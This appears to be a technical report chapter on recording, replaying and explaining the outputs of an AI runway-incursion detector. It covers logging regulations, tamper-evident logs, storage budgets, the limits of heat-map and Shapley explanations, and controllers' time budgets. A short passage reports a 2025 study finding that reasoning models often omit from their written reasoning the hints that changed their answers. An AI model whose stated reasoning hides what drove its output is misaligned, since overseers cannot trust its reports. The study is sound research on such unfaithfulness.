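Rules for cars are more specific about what to record, but they require less. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and brakes itself within a motorway lane. Each such car must have a data storage system for automated driving, which records when the lane-keeping system starts, when it stops and why, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision or a serious failure. Each entry has a date and a time to the second, and an examiner must be able to identify the software version. The data must survive a crash of the severity used in the UN's standard impact tests. When the memory is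 full, new entries replace the oldest.

This record can show whether the driver or the car was in control, which is often the first thing a court wants to know. The regulation does not require the record to include camera images or the system's classification of objects, so investigators cannot use it to determine why the car failed to detect an obstacle. The UN's vehicle forum has since drafted broader rules for automated driving systems, which also provide for data storage.

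In the United States, the federal rule Part 563 standardises the event data recorders that manufacturers choose to install. These recorders store a few seconds of speed, braking and accelerator data when an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. The rule originally required five seconds of pre-crash data, and a December 2024 amendment lengthens this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. A car that strikes a pedestrian may not slow down enough to trigger the recorder. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, investigators could follow the system's changing classifications of the victim only because the developer had recorded far more than such a recorder stores, for its own purposes.

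| Rule or guidance | When it calls for recording | What the record contains | Enough to replay an output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, EXP-09 | Whenever the system operates | Inputs, outputs and interactions with the user | Yes, if the developer also kept the model |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Throughout the system's lifetime | Events relevant to the three purposes | Not necessarily |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | At listed events | The event, the reason, the time and the software version | No |
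| US Part 563 | Around a crash | Speed, braking and similar data | No |

### Replaying the 06:42 frame

Suppose that the airport kept everything. An engineer would replay the alarm as follows.

1. Retrieve the input. Ideally this means both the raw frame from the camera and the version that reached the model after resizing and correction for light. With only the second, the engineer could reproduce the score but could not tell whether the correction had turned a dull puddle into a bright rectangle.
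2. Repeat the preprocessing. The engineer runs the original resizing and correction code on the raw frame and compares the result with the stored version. Two image-processing libraries may resize the same picture slightly differently.
3. Load the weights, the parameters that the model acquired in training. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, confirms that this is the right file, since changing even one bit of the file changes the code.
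4. Restore the configuration. This includes the threshold of 0.7, the area that counts as runway and the numerical precision. If the detector combines each frame with earlier ones, the engineer also needs those frames or whatever the detector retained from them.
5. Restore any randomness. A program that uses random numbers usually generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. A typical image detector uses none after training. Language models often do, because they choose each word partly by chance. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a fixed model of this kind can give different outputs for identical inputs.
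6. Match the hardware and software, including the type of processor, its driver and the mathematical libraries.
7. Run the model and compare the score, label and box with those in the log.

Even with the right files, the engineer may not get exactly 0.83. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. Single-precision arithmetic, which is common in neural networks, keeps about seven significant digits, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because rounding removes the 1. If the order is changed to (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, the answer is 1. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many parallel units and may combine their results in a different order on each run. Another model of processor may divide the sum differently.

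These differences are usually tiny. A replay that returned 0.8300002 would still raise the alarm. But if the original score had been 0.7000001, a replay might return 0.6999999 and raise no alarm. Detectors also make all-or-nothing choices, such as which of two overlapping boxes to discard. A tiny difference in score can reverse such a choice and give the object a different label or position.

The developer should therefore measure the normal variation before the detector enters service, perhaps by replaying 1,000 known frames on both the airport's hardware and the laboratory's. If the scores never differ by more than 0.0001, a replay score of 0.41 suggests that the record is wrong or incomplete, since rounding is very unlikely to explain the difference. Developers can often force a processor to add numbers in a fixed order. This may slow it down, but the delay may be acceptable for a detector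 that has a tenth of a second to process each frame.

Not knowing which version ran is a more serious problem than rounding. Suppose the log gives the version as 4.2, but the developer later corrected a setting without changing the number. Two different systems then share a version number, and a replay on the wrong one may look convincing. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking for version control that makes earlier states of the system reproducible, and for a record of which data went into which model. A hash of the weights, code and configuration in each log entry would resolve the ambiguity, provided that someone has kept the files.

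There is little excuse for losing the parameter file, since 300 megabytes takes up less space than five seconds of uncompressed video. Old hardware is harder to preserve. Its maker may have stopped selling it by the time a court takes up the case, so the airport may need to keep a spare unit. If a replay is impossible, the logged score is still evidence of what the detector passed on, but the engineer can't experiment with the frame to find out why it got that score.

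### Protecting the record

The airport and the developer both have an interest in what the log shows, and one of them usually holds it. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. In a common design, each record *rₙ* is stored with a hash *hₙ* computed from that record and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes the score of 0.83 to 0.63, the hashes of that record and all later ones no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the airport should send the latest hash every day to someone independent, such as the aviation authority. The hash may be only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the frames.

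CEN's draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. A chain of hashes guarantees neither, because it preserves any wrong frame the recorder stored and can't include a frame the recorder never wrote. Numbering the frames helps with completeness. At ten frames a second, an hour should contain 36,000 entries, so a total of 35,990 means that one second's worth of frames is missing.

Clocks cause less obvious errors, such as making events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the detector logs its warning at 06:42:05 and the tower's voice recorder has the controller saying "go around" at 06:42:07. The controller seems to have reacted to the warning. But if the detector's clock was three seconds slow, the warning appeared at 06:42:08, after the controller had spoken for some other reason. The airport should synchronise the camera, detector, tower display and voice recorder to one time source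 and log the remaining error of each clock. A frame counter also keeps the frames in order when a clock jumps.

Searching the wrong time period can make evidence seem not to exist. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps engineers at Meta find the causes of computing failures. The company's monitoring systems differ in their clocks, access permissions and retention periods. An empty search result is evidence that something did not happen only if the engineer searched the right system for the right period and the search worked. An airport engineer who confuses local time with universal time could search the wrong hour and conclude that there was no alarm.

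Ghosh and colleagues also note that monitoring data may expire before anyone evaluates an incident. An investigation can easily outlast the AI Act's six months, so the airport needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as somebody reports an event. The suspension should cover the model version as well as the log.

Keeping the records for a long time reduces privacy, because the frames may show ground staff at work and the voice recordings identify controllers. Blurring faces is a common protection, but it changes the pixels the detector processed, so a replay on the blurred frame may give a different score. The airport could encrypt the originals, let very few people open them, and use blurred copies for training and routine review. Scores and times are less sensitive, though combining them with a staff roster would show who was on duty during each false alarm.

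### A storage budget for the runway

A colour frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels, with three bytes for each pixel, takes 6.2 megabytes (MB). At ten frames a second, the camera produces 62 MB a second, 224 gigabytes (GB) an hour and 5.4 terabytes (TB) a day. If the outputs take 200 bytes a frame, they come to 7.2 MB an hour, so the frames need about 31,000 times as much space. The airport can keep every score for years, so its main storage decision is about the images.

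One option is to hold recent frames in a temporary buffer and save them only when an alarm occurs. Saving 120 seconds, perhaps 90 before the alarm and 30 after it, takes 7.5 GB. The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming one alarm a day over six months (183 days).

| What the airport keeps | Storage | What it has on the false alarm at 06:42 | What it has on a vehicle that scored 0.55 |
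|---|---|---|---|
| The output for every frame, for six months | 32 GB | The scores before, during and after | The scores, but no image |
| 120 seconds of frames around each alarm, for six months | 1.4 TB | Everything needed for a replay, apart from the model | Nothing |
| Every frame from the last 24 hours | 5.4 TB | The frames, if somebody saves them within a day | The frames, if somebody saves them within a day |
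| Every frame for six months | 980 TB | The frames | The frames |

Compression can reduce these figures, but ordinary video compression discards detail, and the detector may score the restored frame differently. If the camera already sends compressed video, the airport could store that stream exactly as it arrived without losing anything the detector received. At 8 megabits a second, a plausible rate for such a camera, six months of video would take about 16 TB instead of 980 TB. The airport would also have to keep the software that decompresses the stream for the replay.

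### The vehicle that raised no alarm

At 07:10 on the same wet morning, a fire truck stops on the runway for 40 seconds. The detector processes 400 frames of it and never scores one above 0.55, so it raises no alarm. The controller sees the truck from the window and delays a departure. A recorder triggered by alarms saves none of the frames, and the buffer overwrites them within minutes. The airport has two minutes of video from the false alarm at 06:42, when the runway was empty, but no video of the missed truck, which was the more dangerous failure.

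Over six months, such a recorder would also give a misleading picture of the detector. The airport would have frames from every alarm, so it could calculate what share of the alarms were false, but not what share of the vehicles the detector missed. An engineer who used only the saved frames to improve the detector would see many false alarms and no misses, and might well raise the threshold, which would make the detector miss more vehicles.

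Keeping the output for every frame helps with the fire truck, since 40 seconds of scores near 0.5 stand out against an empty runway that normally scores 0.1. But if the detector misses the truck completely and scores it 0.08, the airport needs a trigger that does not depend on the detector. The recorder could save the buffer whenever the ground radar detects an object that the detector does not, an aircraft goes around, or the controller presses a button. Each of these triggers can also fail. For example, the radar may miss the same vehicle, and a busy controller may forget the button.

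Reviewing randomly sampled frames can reveal misses that nobody noticed. Saving one frame a minute takes 9 GB a day, or 1.6 TB over six months. If a vehicle is on the runway 1 percent of the time, about 2,600 of those frames will show one, and a person can check them to estimate how often the detector misses one. Samples should supplement the continuous log of outputs, since *ComplianceAtlas* counts logging by sampling alone as a gap in compliance.

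Together, the outputs, the last 24 hours of frames, the excerpts around alarms and the random samples would take about 8.4 TB, which fits on one large hard disk. Each excerpt saved by the other triggers would add 7.5 GB. The controller who saw the fire truck would have until the next morning to report it before the frames are deleted.

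## Can an explanation of a model's output be trusted as evidence?

Suppose a replay of the 06:42 frame gives 0.83 again. An engineer runs an explanation tool on the frame and gets a heat map, a copy of the picture in which colour marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The brightest region is a puddle near the runway edge. The engineer could write that the detector mistook a puddle for a vehicle. The heat map supports that conclusion only if it is faithful, meaning that the marked pixels really did drive the detector's output, and the engineer can't determine this by looking at the map.

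### How the main methods work

Many heat maps use the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the score and x is the frame. For each pixel, the gradient measures how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, but not the effect of a large change. If the score rises with the brightness of a puddle and then levels off, a very bright puddle has a gradient of zero, even though a dark puddle would have scored far lower.

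Integrated Gradients deals with this by comparing the frame with a baseline x̄, often a black image. It takes the gradient at many steps between the two, averages the results and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the frame's score and the baseline's, but each value depends on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, x − x̄ is zero for every black pixel, so a black tyre gets a value of zero however heavily the detector relies on it.

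The tests below include two other variants. Grad-CAM takes the gradient with respect to one of the network's last layers, which gives a coarse map of regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and its maps have crisp outlines.

LIME does not need to look inside the model. It divides the frame into regions, makes many copies with different regions masked, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

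score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ

Here zⱼ is 1 if the copy keeps region *j* and 0 if the region is masked. A weight of 0.4 for the puddle would mean that keeping the puddle adds about 0.4 to the score. The formula cannot represent a detector that responds to a puddle and a white line together but to neither alone.

A counterfactual explanation has the advantage that anyone can check it by running the model on the altered input. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give examples from another network, which predicts whether an intensive-care patient should stay on a ventilator. A prediction above 0.5 means the patient should stay on, and the prediction for one 78-year-old woman was 0.93. Changing five recorded values, including the ventilator mode and the result of a breathing trial, lowered it to 0.44.

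Jia and colleagues take five to be the smallest number of changes that would reverse this prediction. They treat this as a sign of robustness, although they add that one patient is not enough to establish it. But their tool generated only three counterfactuals, so they cannot rule out that fewer changes would be enough. A counterfactual also describes only the model's behavior. Changing the ventilator mode at the bedside might reverse the prediction without making the woman any readier to breathe on her own.

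Interpretable models, such as small decision trees and logistic regression, need no separate explanation. Logistic regression, for example, gives each input a fixed weight. Even these models become hard to interpret when they have a great many inputs.

### Two answers from one Shapley formula

SHAP methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the output. For a model with *d* inputs, the credit for input *i* is

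φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than *i*. The value v(S) is the output the model would give if only the inputs in S were known, so the second bracket is the change in output when input *i* becomes known too. The first bracket weights each change so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

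The formula does not define what it means for an input to be unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common conventions. The marginal convention replaces an unknown input with values drawn from the data, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional convention uses only values that occur with the known inputs. The two conventions always agree only when the inputs are independent of one another.

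An invented model shows how much they can differ. Two metal sensors in the pavement, A and B, always agree, and each reads 1 half the time. The model outputs whatever A reads and ignores B. Both sensors now read 1.

| Known readings | Value under the marginal convention | Value under the conditional convention |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

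The only difference is in the row for B. Under the marginal convention, knowing B leaves A as likely to be 0 as 1, so the expected output is 0.5. Under the conditional convention, B = 1 implies A = 1, so the expected output is 1. With two inputs, the Shapley formula averages what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

- Marginal: A gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and B gets ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.
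- Conditional: A gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and B gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

Both divisions follow correctly from the formula, and both add up to 0.5, the output minus its average. Yet an engineer checking whether the model used sensor B would conclude from one that it did not, and from the other that it used sensor B as much as sensor A.

The marginal answer is better for somebody investigating this model, because cutting the cable to B would not change the output. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses nearly the same example to argue that conditional values can mislead when inputs are highly correlated. However, the marginal convention includes cases that never happen, such as A = 0 and B = 1. That is harmless here, but a neural network may behave erratically on combinations absent from its training data, and this would affect the credits.

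Conditional Shapley values suit someone who wants to know what information the output carries. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which a lender's model is not given an applicant's race but uses a stand-in for it. Conditional values can help expose the stand-in because they give credit to correlated inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) found that marginal values were better at showing applicants how to change a model's prediction, while conditional values recovered more of the true factors in a study of genetic data.

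Readers therefore cannot interpret Shapley values if a report omits the convention. Sarpong and Commey extend the point to all methods that divide an output among its inputs, since they all rely on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions, such as the baseline, how the method represents a missing input and the kind of alteration it applies.

### Does the heat map depend on the model at all?

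*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular heat maps had little to do with the model they were meant to explain. The researchers replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and measured how similar the heat maps were before and after. Randomizing the parameters destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that describes that learning should change substantially.

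The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation, and a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same map for a network with random weights as for the trained one. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The pattern of positive and negative values in its map of a bird broke down almost at once, but the map still looked like a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so someone looking at it would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

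A second test shuffled the labels in the training data. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95 percent accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise digits.

Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any learning. The two looked very similar. In the runway example, a method of this kind would outline the puddle because the puddle has a sharp edge, regardless of what raised the score.

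*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized the test because its results depend on the images. When the researchers built pictures containing two objects and trained networks to name only one, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore pass on another, so the airport would need to run the test on its own detector with its own frames. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to object detectors.

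Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends in some way on the model's parameters. The map may still misdescribe what they do. Developers continue to use the test as a first check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image network designed to show the contribution of each patch of a picture, and reports that the maps changed greatly after randomisation.

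### When methods disagree

An engineer who distrusts one explanation method may try several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

Krishna and colleagues measured how much six explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, disagreed. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order of importance, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. On criminal defendants' records, which had seven inputs each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative correlation for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important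 words in the same position.

For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of about 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. The high figure is encouraging for the runway example, where an investigator is interested in regions such as puddles. But LIME and KernelSHAP both work by removing regions and fitting a weighted linear formula, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent methods would be.

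In a survey on how practitioners choose between conflicting explanations, 86 percent of responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do. An investigator faced with conflicting explanations could, in good faith, choose the one that fits the theory they already hold.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree about it. This may be convenient for a developer who wants to present one consistent account, but an auditor cannot treat agreement that the developer trained into the model as independent support for either explanation.

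### What an attribution leaves open

Even a method that passes the randomisation test and agrees with other methods may not show how a small change to the input would affect the output. Suppose a detector's score depends only on the brightness of one patch, and the score averages 0.10 but is 0.83 for a particular frame. Any method whose credits must add up to the difference will give the patch 0.73, because nothing else affects the score. The patch gets 0.73 whether making it slightly brighter would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, so an engineer cannot use that figure to determine whether a small change in camera exposure would have prevented the alarm.

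Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the credits add up as above, and linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near the present input, such as "the score rises with brightness" and "the score falls". Any rule that relies on the credits alone satisfies

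specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the second description when it is true, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of keeping to the first when that is true. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no such rule can guarantee better than random guessing.

The theorem requires a model that can behave one way near the present input and quite differently far from it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. It also concerns only what a method can guarantee. A method could fail in the worst case and still work for most models that engineers actually train.

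Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They moved individual inputs up and down by a tenth of their range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the credit each explanation method gave an input could have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

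The image result is less damaging for the runway than it sounds, because the experiments altered one pixel at a time and an investigator would alter a whole puddle. However, the proof also extends to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a more favorable result for groups: when inputs are correlated, credits for separate inputs fail even for very simple functions, but credits for suitable groups can succeed. It also presents networks that compute their predictions from such groups.

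Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more laborious approach of defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. In their example, an examiner wants to know whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. Under an assumption about how abruptly the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real response more than 90 percent of the time without ever reporting a false one. At the runway detector's ten frames a second, that would take 33 minutes, which is far too slow for the controller but easily manageable for an investigator.

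### Comparing explanations with experts' judgement

Medical researchers have often tested heat maps by asking whether they highlight what a specialist would. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of disease. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven methods located disease less well than a human expert.

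A mismatch of this kind could mean either that the map is unfaithful or that it faithfully shows a network relying on the wrong part of the image. A close match is ambiguous too, because an unfaithful method that tends to highlight conspicuous objects will often highlight the tumour. The comparison measures whether an explanation is plausible to an expert. That is a useful test of a tool meant to point out tumours, but weak evidence about what the network computed.

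In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. A generative model altered each picture of the skin until the classifier changed its prediction, and dermatologists then described the differences between the versions. The classifiers relied on the pigment patterns that dermatologists use, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

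A pair of images is much more informative than a heat map because it shows what changed. A heat map can show that the surrounding skin mattered, but not whether its colour, texture or hair was responsible. Each pair also records a direct test, since the classifier has processed both versions. However, the generative model adds uncertainty. It may change several properties together because they usually occur together, and it cannot reveal a dependence on something it never alters. For the runway, an engineer might generate the 06:42 scene with a dry surface and find that the score fell, without knowing whether the puddle or the duller light was responsible.

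### Written reasons

An explanation in words is easier to read than any of these, and a developer could add a language model that describes each alarm. But if the language model received only the frame and the score, its sentence about a puddle would be a guess about another system's behaviour, and could be fluent whether or not it was accurate.

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text is at least part of what produces the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how complete this written reasoning is. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

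Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may be quite different for current ones. The method will stay useful longer than the numbers. An experimenter changes something in the input, establishes that the answer depends on the change, and then checks whether the explanation mentions it. Investigators should be especially careful about relying on an explanation to conclude that the model did not use some piece of information.

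### Interpretable models, validation or a safety argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, concludes that developers should use interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, rather than rely on explanations of opaque ones. As Jia and colleagues summarise her argument, an explanation added afterwards "must be wrong" to some extent, because one that matched the model completely could replace it.

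The argument works well against a simple model meant to stand in for a complicated one, but less well against a local explanation. The statement "masking this puddle lowers the score to 0.22" can be entirely true of one frame without being a substitute for the detector.

Interpretable models can also perform worse than less interpretable ones. Jia and colleagues compared six types of model on their ventilator data. Their performance measure can be read as the chance that a model ranks a random patient from one class above a random patient from the other. The neural network they chose scored 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. Logistic regression would therefore misrank about 10 more pairs in every 100 than the neural network. A specialist might have built a better interpretable model, so the gap is not inevitable. Jia and colleagues agree that developers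 should prefer the interpretable model when performance is similar.

Interpretable options are more limited for a camera, because nobody can usefully inspect a separate weight for each of an image's six million numbers. Networks that divide their score among patches or groups of pixels partly solve this. They could show how much the puddle contributed to the score, but not why the network scored it as vehicle-like.

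In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) are sceptical for a different reason. They doubt that current methods can reassure anyone about an individual decision, and they recommend thoroughly validating the model's performance on varied data instead. No explanation can show that the model's reasons were good, so people tend to fill that gap with their own assumptions. A clinician who sees a heat map over the relevant part of the lung may assume that the network used the same features the clinician would have used.

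They are probably right about the decision to approve the runway detector. The certifier would learn more from a test on 5,000 wet-morning frames than from 5,000 heat maps. But validation measures error rates, and an investigator has to explain a single error. Knowing that the detector raises a false alarm on 2 percent of wet mornings would not by itself show what the 06:42 alarm had in common with the others.

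Jia and colleagues give explanations a limited role in a safety case. The main claim in their example is that the ventilator network makes its predictions in good time. Separate branches cover the network's data, model choice, training, measured performance, software and clinical validity. Explanations support only some of these. In a DeepLIFT chart, for instance, sedation, oxygen level and ventilator settings had the greatest weight, which agrees with clinical checklists. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety".

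The team also used an explanation to choose its training data. Some patients had needed their breathing tube reinserted within 48 hours, and the team was unsure whether to include them. It trained one network with these patients and one without, picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed, and estimated which training examples had affected that prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from the reinserted group, so the team excluded the whole group. A single test patient is weak evidence for that decision, although a wider plot of influential examples also supported it.

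The safety case is weakest where it assumes that the chart reflects how the network works. Jia and colleagues justify DeepLIFT by its design, which copes with levelling-off and sudden jumps in the gradient, but they do not report a randomisation test or any other check that it described this particular network correctly. If the chart were unfaithful, its agreement with clinical checklists would show only that it was plausible. McDermid and colleagues similarly warn that explanations which appear more rigorous than they are create unjustified trust.

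### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

A common reply to all these criticisms is that an explanation needn't be reliable if engineers use it only to decide what to test. On this view, the engineer uses the heat map to form the hypothesis that the puddle raised the score, then tests it by intervening on the model.

The engineer might replace the puddle with dry asphalt copied from elsewhere in the frame. Suppose the score falls from 0.83 to 0.22. The engineer should then make the same kind of replacement in 50 other places of equal size. If none of these changes the score by more than 0.05, the engineer has good evidence that this puddle was needed for the alarm. This is much better evidence than the map because it consists of the detector's actual responses to altered images.

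The edit may itself change the detector's score by making the frame look unnatural, so the engineer should fill the removed area in different ways and check that the result doesn't depend on the choice. If a puddle and a painted line would each have been enough to produce a high score, removing only one leaves the score high, and the engineer may wrongly rule out both. A result for one frame also does not establish a general fault. To claim that puddles cause false alarms, the engineer would have to add puddles to, say, 200 dry frames and see how often the score passes 0.7.

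A harder problem is that the engineer tests only the regions the map highlights. If the cause was a smear on the lens that the map didn't highlight, the engineer won't think to test the effect of removing it. Testing some unhighlighted regions partly guards against this.

Because the intervention provides the proof, the explanation's role is to help the engineer choose what to mask. It is most useful when the cause is a combination of regions, provided that it guides the search better than chance. If the engineer divides the frame into 144 squares, masking each in turn takes 144 runs, or about 14 seconds at the detector's normal speed, so no heat map is needed. Masking every pair takes 10,296 runs, or 17 minutes. Masking every group of three takes 487,344 runs and more than 13 hours, and testing every larger group soon becomes impossible. To check whether the explanation guides the search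 better than chance, the engineer can compare how far the score falls when they mask the highlighted squares and when they mask the same number at random.

Someone who has the recorded frame, the right model and enough time can test the explanation. The controller has to act before anyone can do so, and a court that has a stored heat map but no model cannot test it.

### EASA's objectives on methods and validity

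EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 states that the applicant should identify and document the methods that will meet the explainability needs of developers, certifiers and investigators (objective EXP-03). The applicant should also ensure that the explanations of outputs relevant to the end user's task are valid (objective EXP-17).

EXP-03 would put the choice of explanation method on record, which is useful because the explanation depends heavily on the method. If the documents also included the baseline and the Shapley convention, an investigator could at least interpret the results. But an applicant could fully document guided backpropagation and still supply maps that hardly change when the network's trained weights are randomized.

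EXP-17 goes further because it concerns whether the explanation is correct. However, it belongs to the guidance on end users, which does not call for special explanations at level 1A, the runway detector's probable level. The airport's engineers and any later investigator would then rely on methods that the developer had documented but might never have tested for faithfulness. An applicant could address this voluntarily by applying EXP-17's standard to both audiences and submitting the results of randomisation and masking tests on the detector.

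## What can an operator check while there is still time to act?

The experiments that could explain the 06:42 score take minutes at best, but the tower controller has only seconds.

### The time budget

Suppose the warning appears when the landing aircraft is 1,400 metres from the reported vehicle and flying at 70 metres a second. It will get there in 20 seconds. If the radio call takes 5 seconds and the crew need another 5 to respond and start climbing, the controller has 10 seconds to notice the warning, check it and decide.

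These figures are illustrative, but each second brings the aircraft 70 metres closer, so the budget shrinks quickly.

| Distance when the warning appears | Time until the aircraft arrives | Time left for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 m | 30 s | 20 s |
| 1,400 m | 20 s | 10 s |
| 1,050 m | 15 s | 5 s |
| 700 m | 10 s | None |

The controller might spend two of the 10 seconds noticing the warning, three looking at the camera picture, three looking out of the window and two deciding. This leaves time for one or two checks. At 700 metres the controller can only pass the warning on or ignore it.

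The detector can also use up some of this time. If it waited for five high-scoring frames in a row before raising an alarm, it would suppress single-frame glitches, but the wait would take about half a second, or 35 metres of travel.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when real vehicles are rare. Suppose that a vehicle is on the runway in one landing out of 1,000. The detector raises an alarm for 99 percent of these vehicles (its sensitivity) and for 1 percent of the landings on an empty runway. In 100,000 landings, there are 100 vehicles, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms over the other 99,900 landings. The share of alarms that are true is

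99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. If only one landing in 10,000 met a vehicle, the share would be about 1 percent. For half of the alarms to be true at the original rate, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

A second check can make it much easier to tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose the controller looks at the ground radar, which shows 95 percent of real vehicles and wrongly shows something on 5 percent of empty runways. If the radar's errors are independent of the detector's, it will confirm about 94 of the 99 true alarms and 50 of the 999 false ones, so about 65 percent of the confirmed alarms will be true. But the radar would miss about five real vehicles, so a controller who dismissed every unconfirmed alarm would let about five aircraft land on occupied runways.

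The safer rule is to send the aircraft around unless the controller can see that the runway is clear. A needless go-around uses fuel and time and adds to the controller's workload. But when 9 percent of alarms are true and there is no time to check, a go-around is still the better choice if a collision is more than about 10 times as bad as a needless go-around, which it plainly is.

### Confidence and operating conditions

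EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 asks for two kinds of information that could help an operator decide which alarms deserve more attention: a confidence level for the system's output, and whether the system is working in the conditions it was designed for.

Under objective EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on actual measurements or a quantified uncertainty. EXP-07 adds a monitor that checks whether this confidence is within the level specified for the operation. EASA says the indication should be part of the explanation "as needed".

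The detector's raw score would mislead a controller who read 0.83 as "probably a vehicle." Every alarm scores above 0.7, so if the scores were well calibrated, at least seven alarms in ten would be true. In the calculation above, only one in eleven is. This could happen if the developer calibrated the detector on test frames in which vehicles were far more common than on the runway. If half the test frames showed a vehicle, a calibrated score of 0.83 would mean odds of 83 to 17, or about 4.9 to 1. On the runway, the odds before anyone looks at the score are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then gives odds of 4.9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.5 percent. The average for all alarms is higher because some frames score 0.99 or more.

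EXP-05 calls for monitoring both the range and the distribution of the inputs. A range check can immediately flag, for example, any frame darker than a set limit. A distribution check compares many frames with those the developer planned for. On a wet morning with a low sun, brightness and contrast may each be within range even though their combination was rare in the training data. Because the distribution check needs many frames, its result has to reach the controller before the aircraft is on final approach.

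EXP-06 calls for a monitor that checks whether the outputs stay within the expected performance limits. This is difficult in live operation because there is no correct answer to compare each output with. The airport could monitor the number of alarms instead, since ten in an hour would suggest a fault if there is normally one a day.

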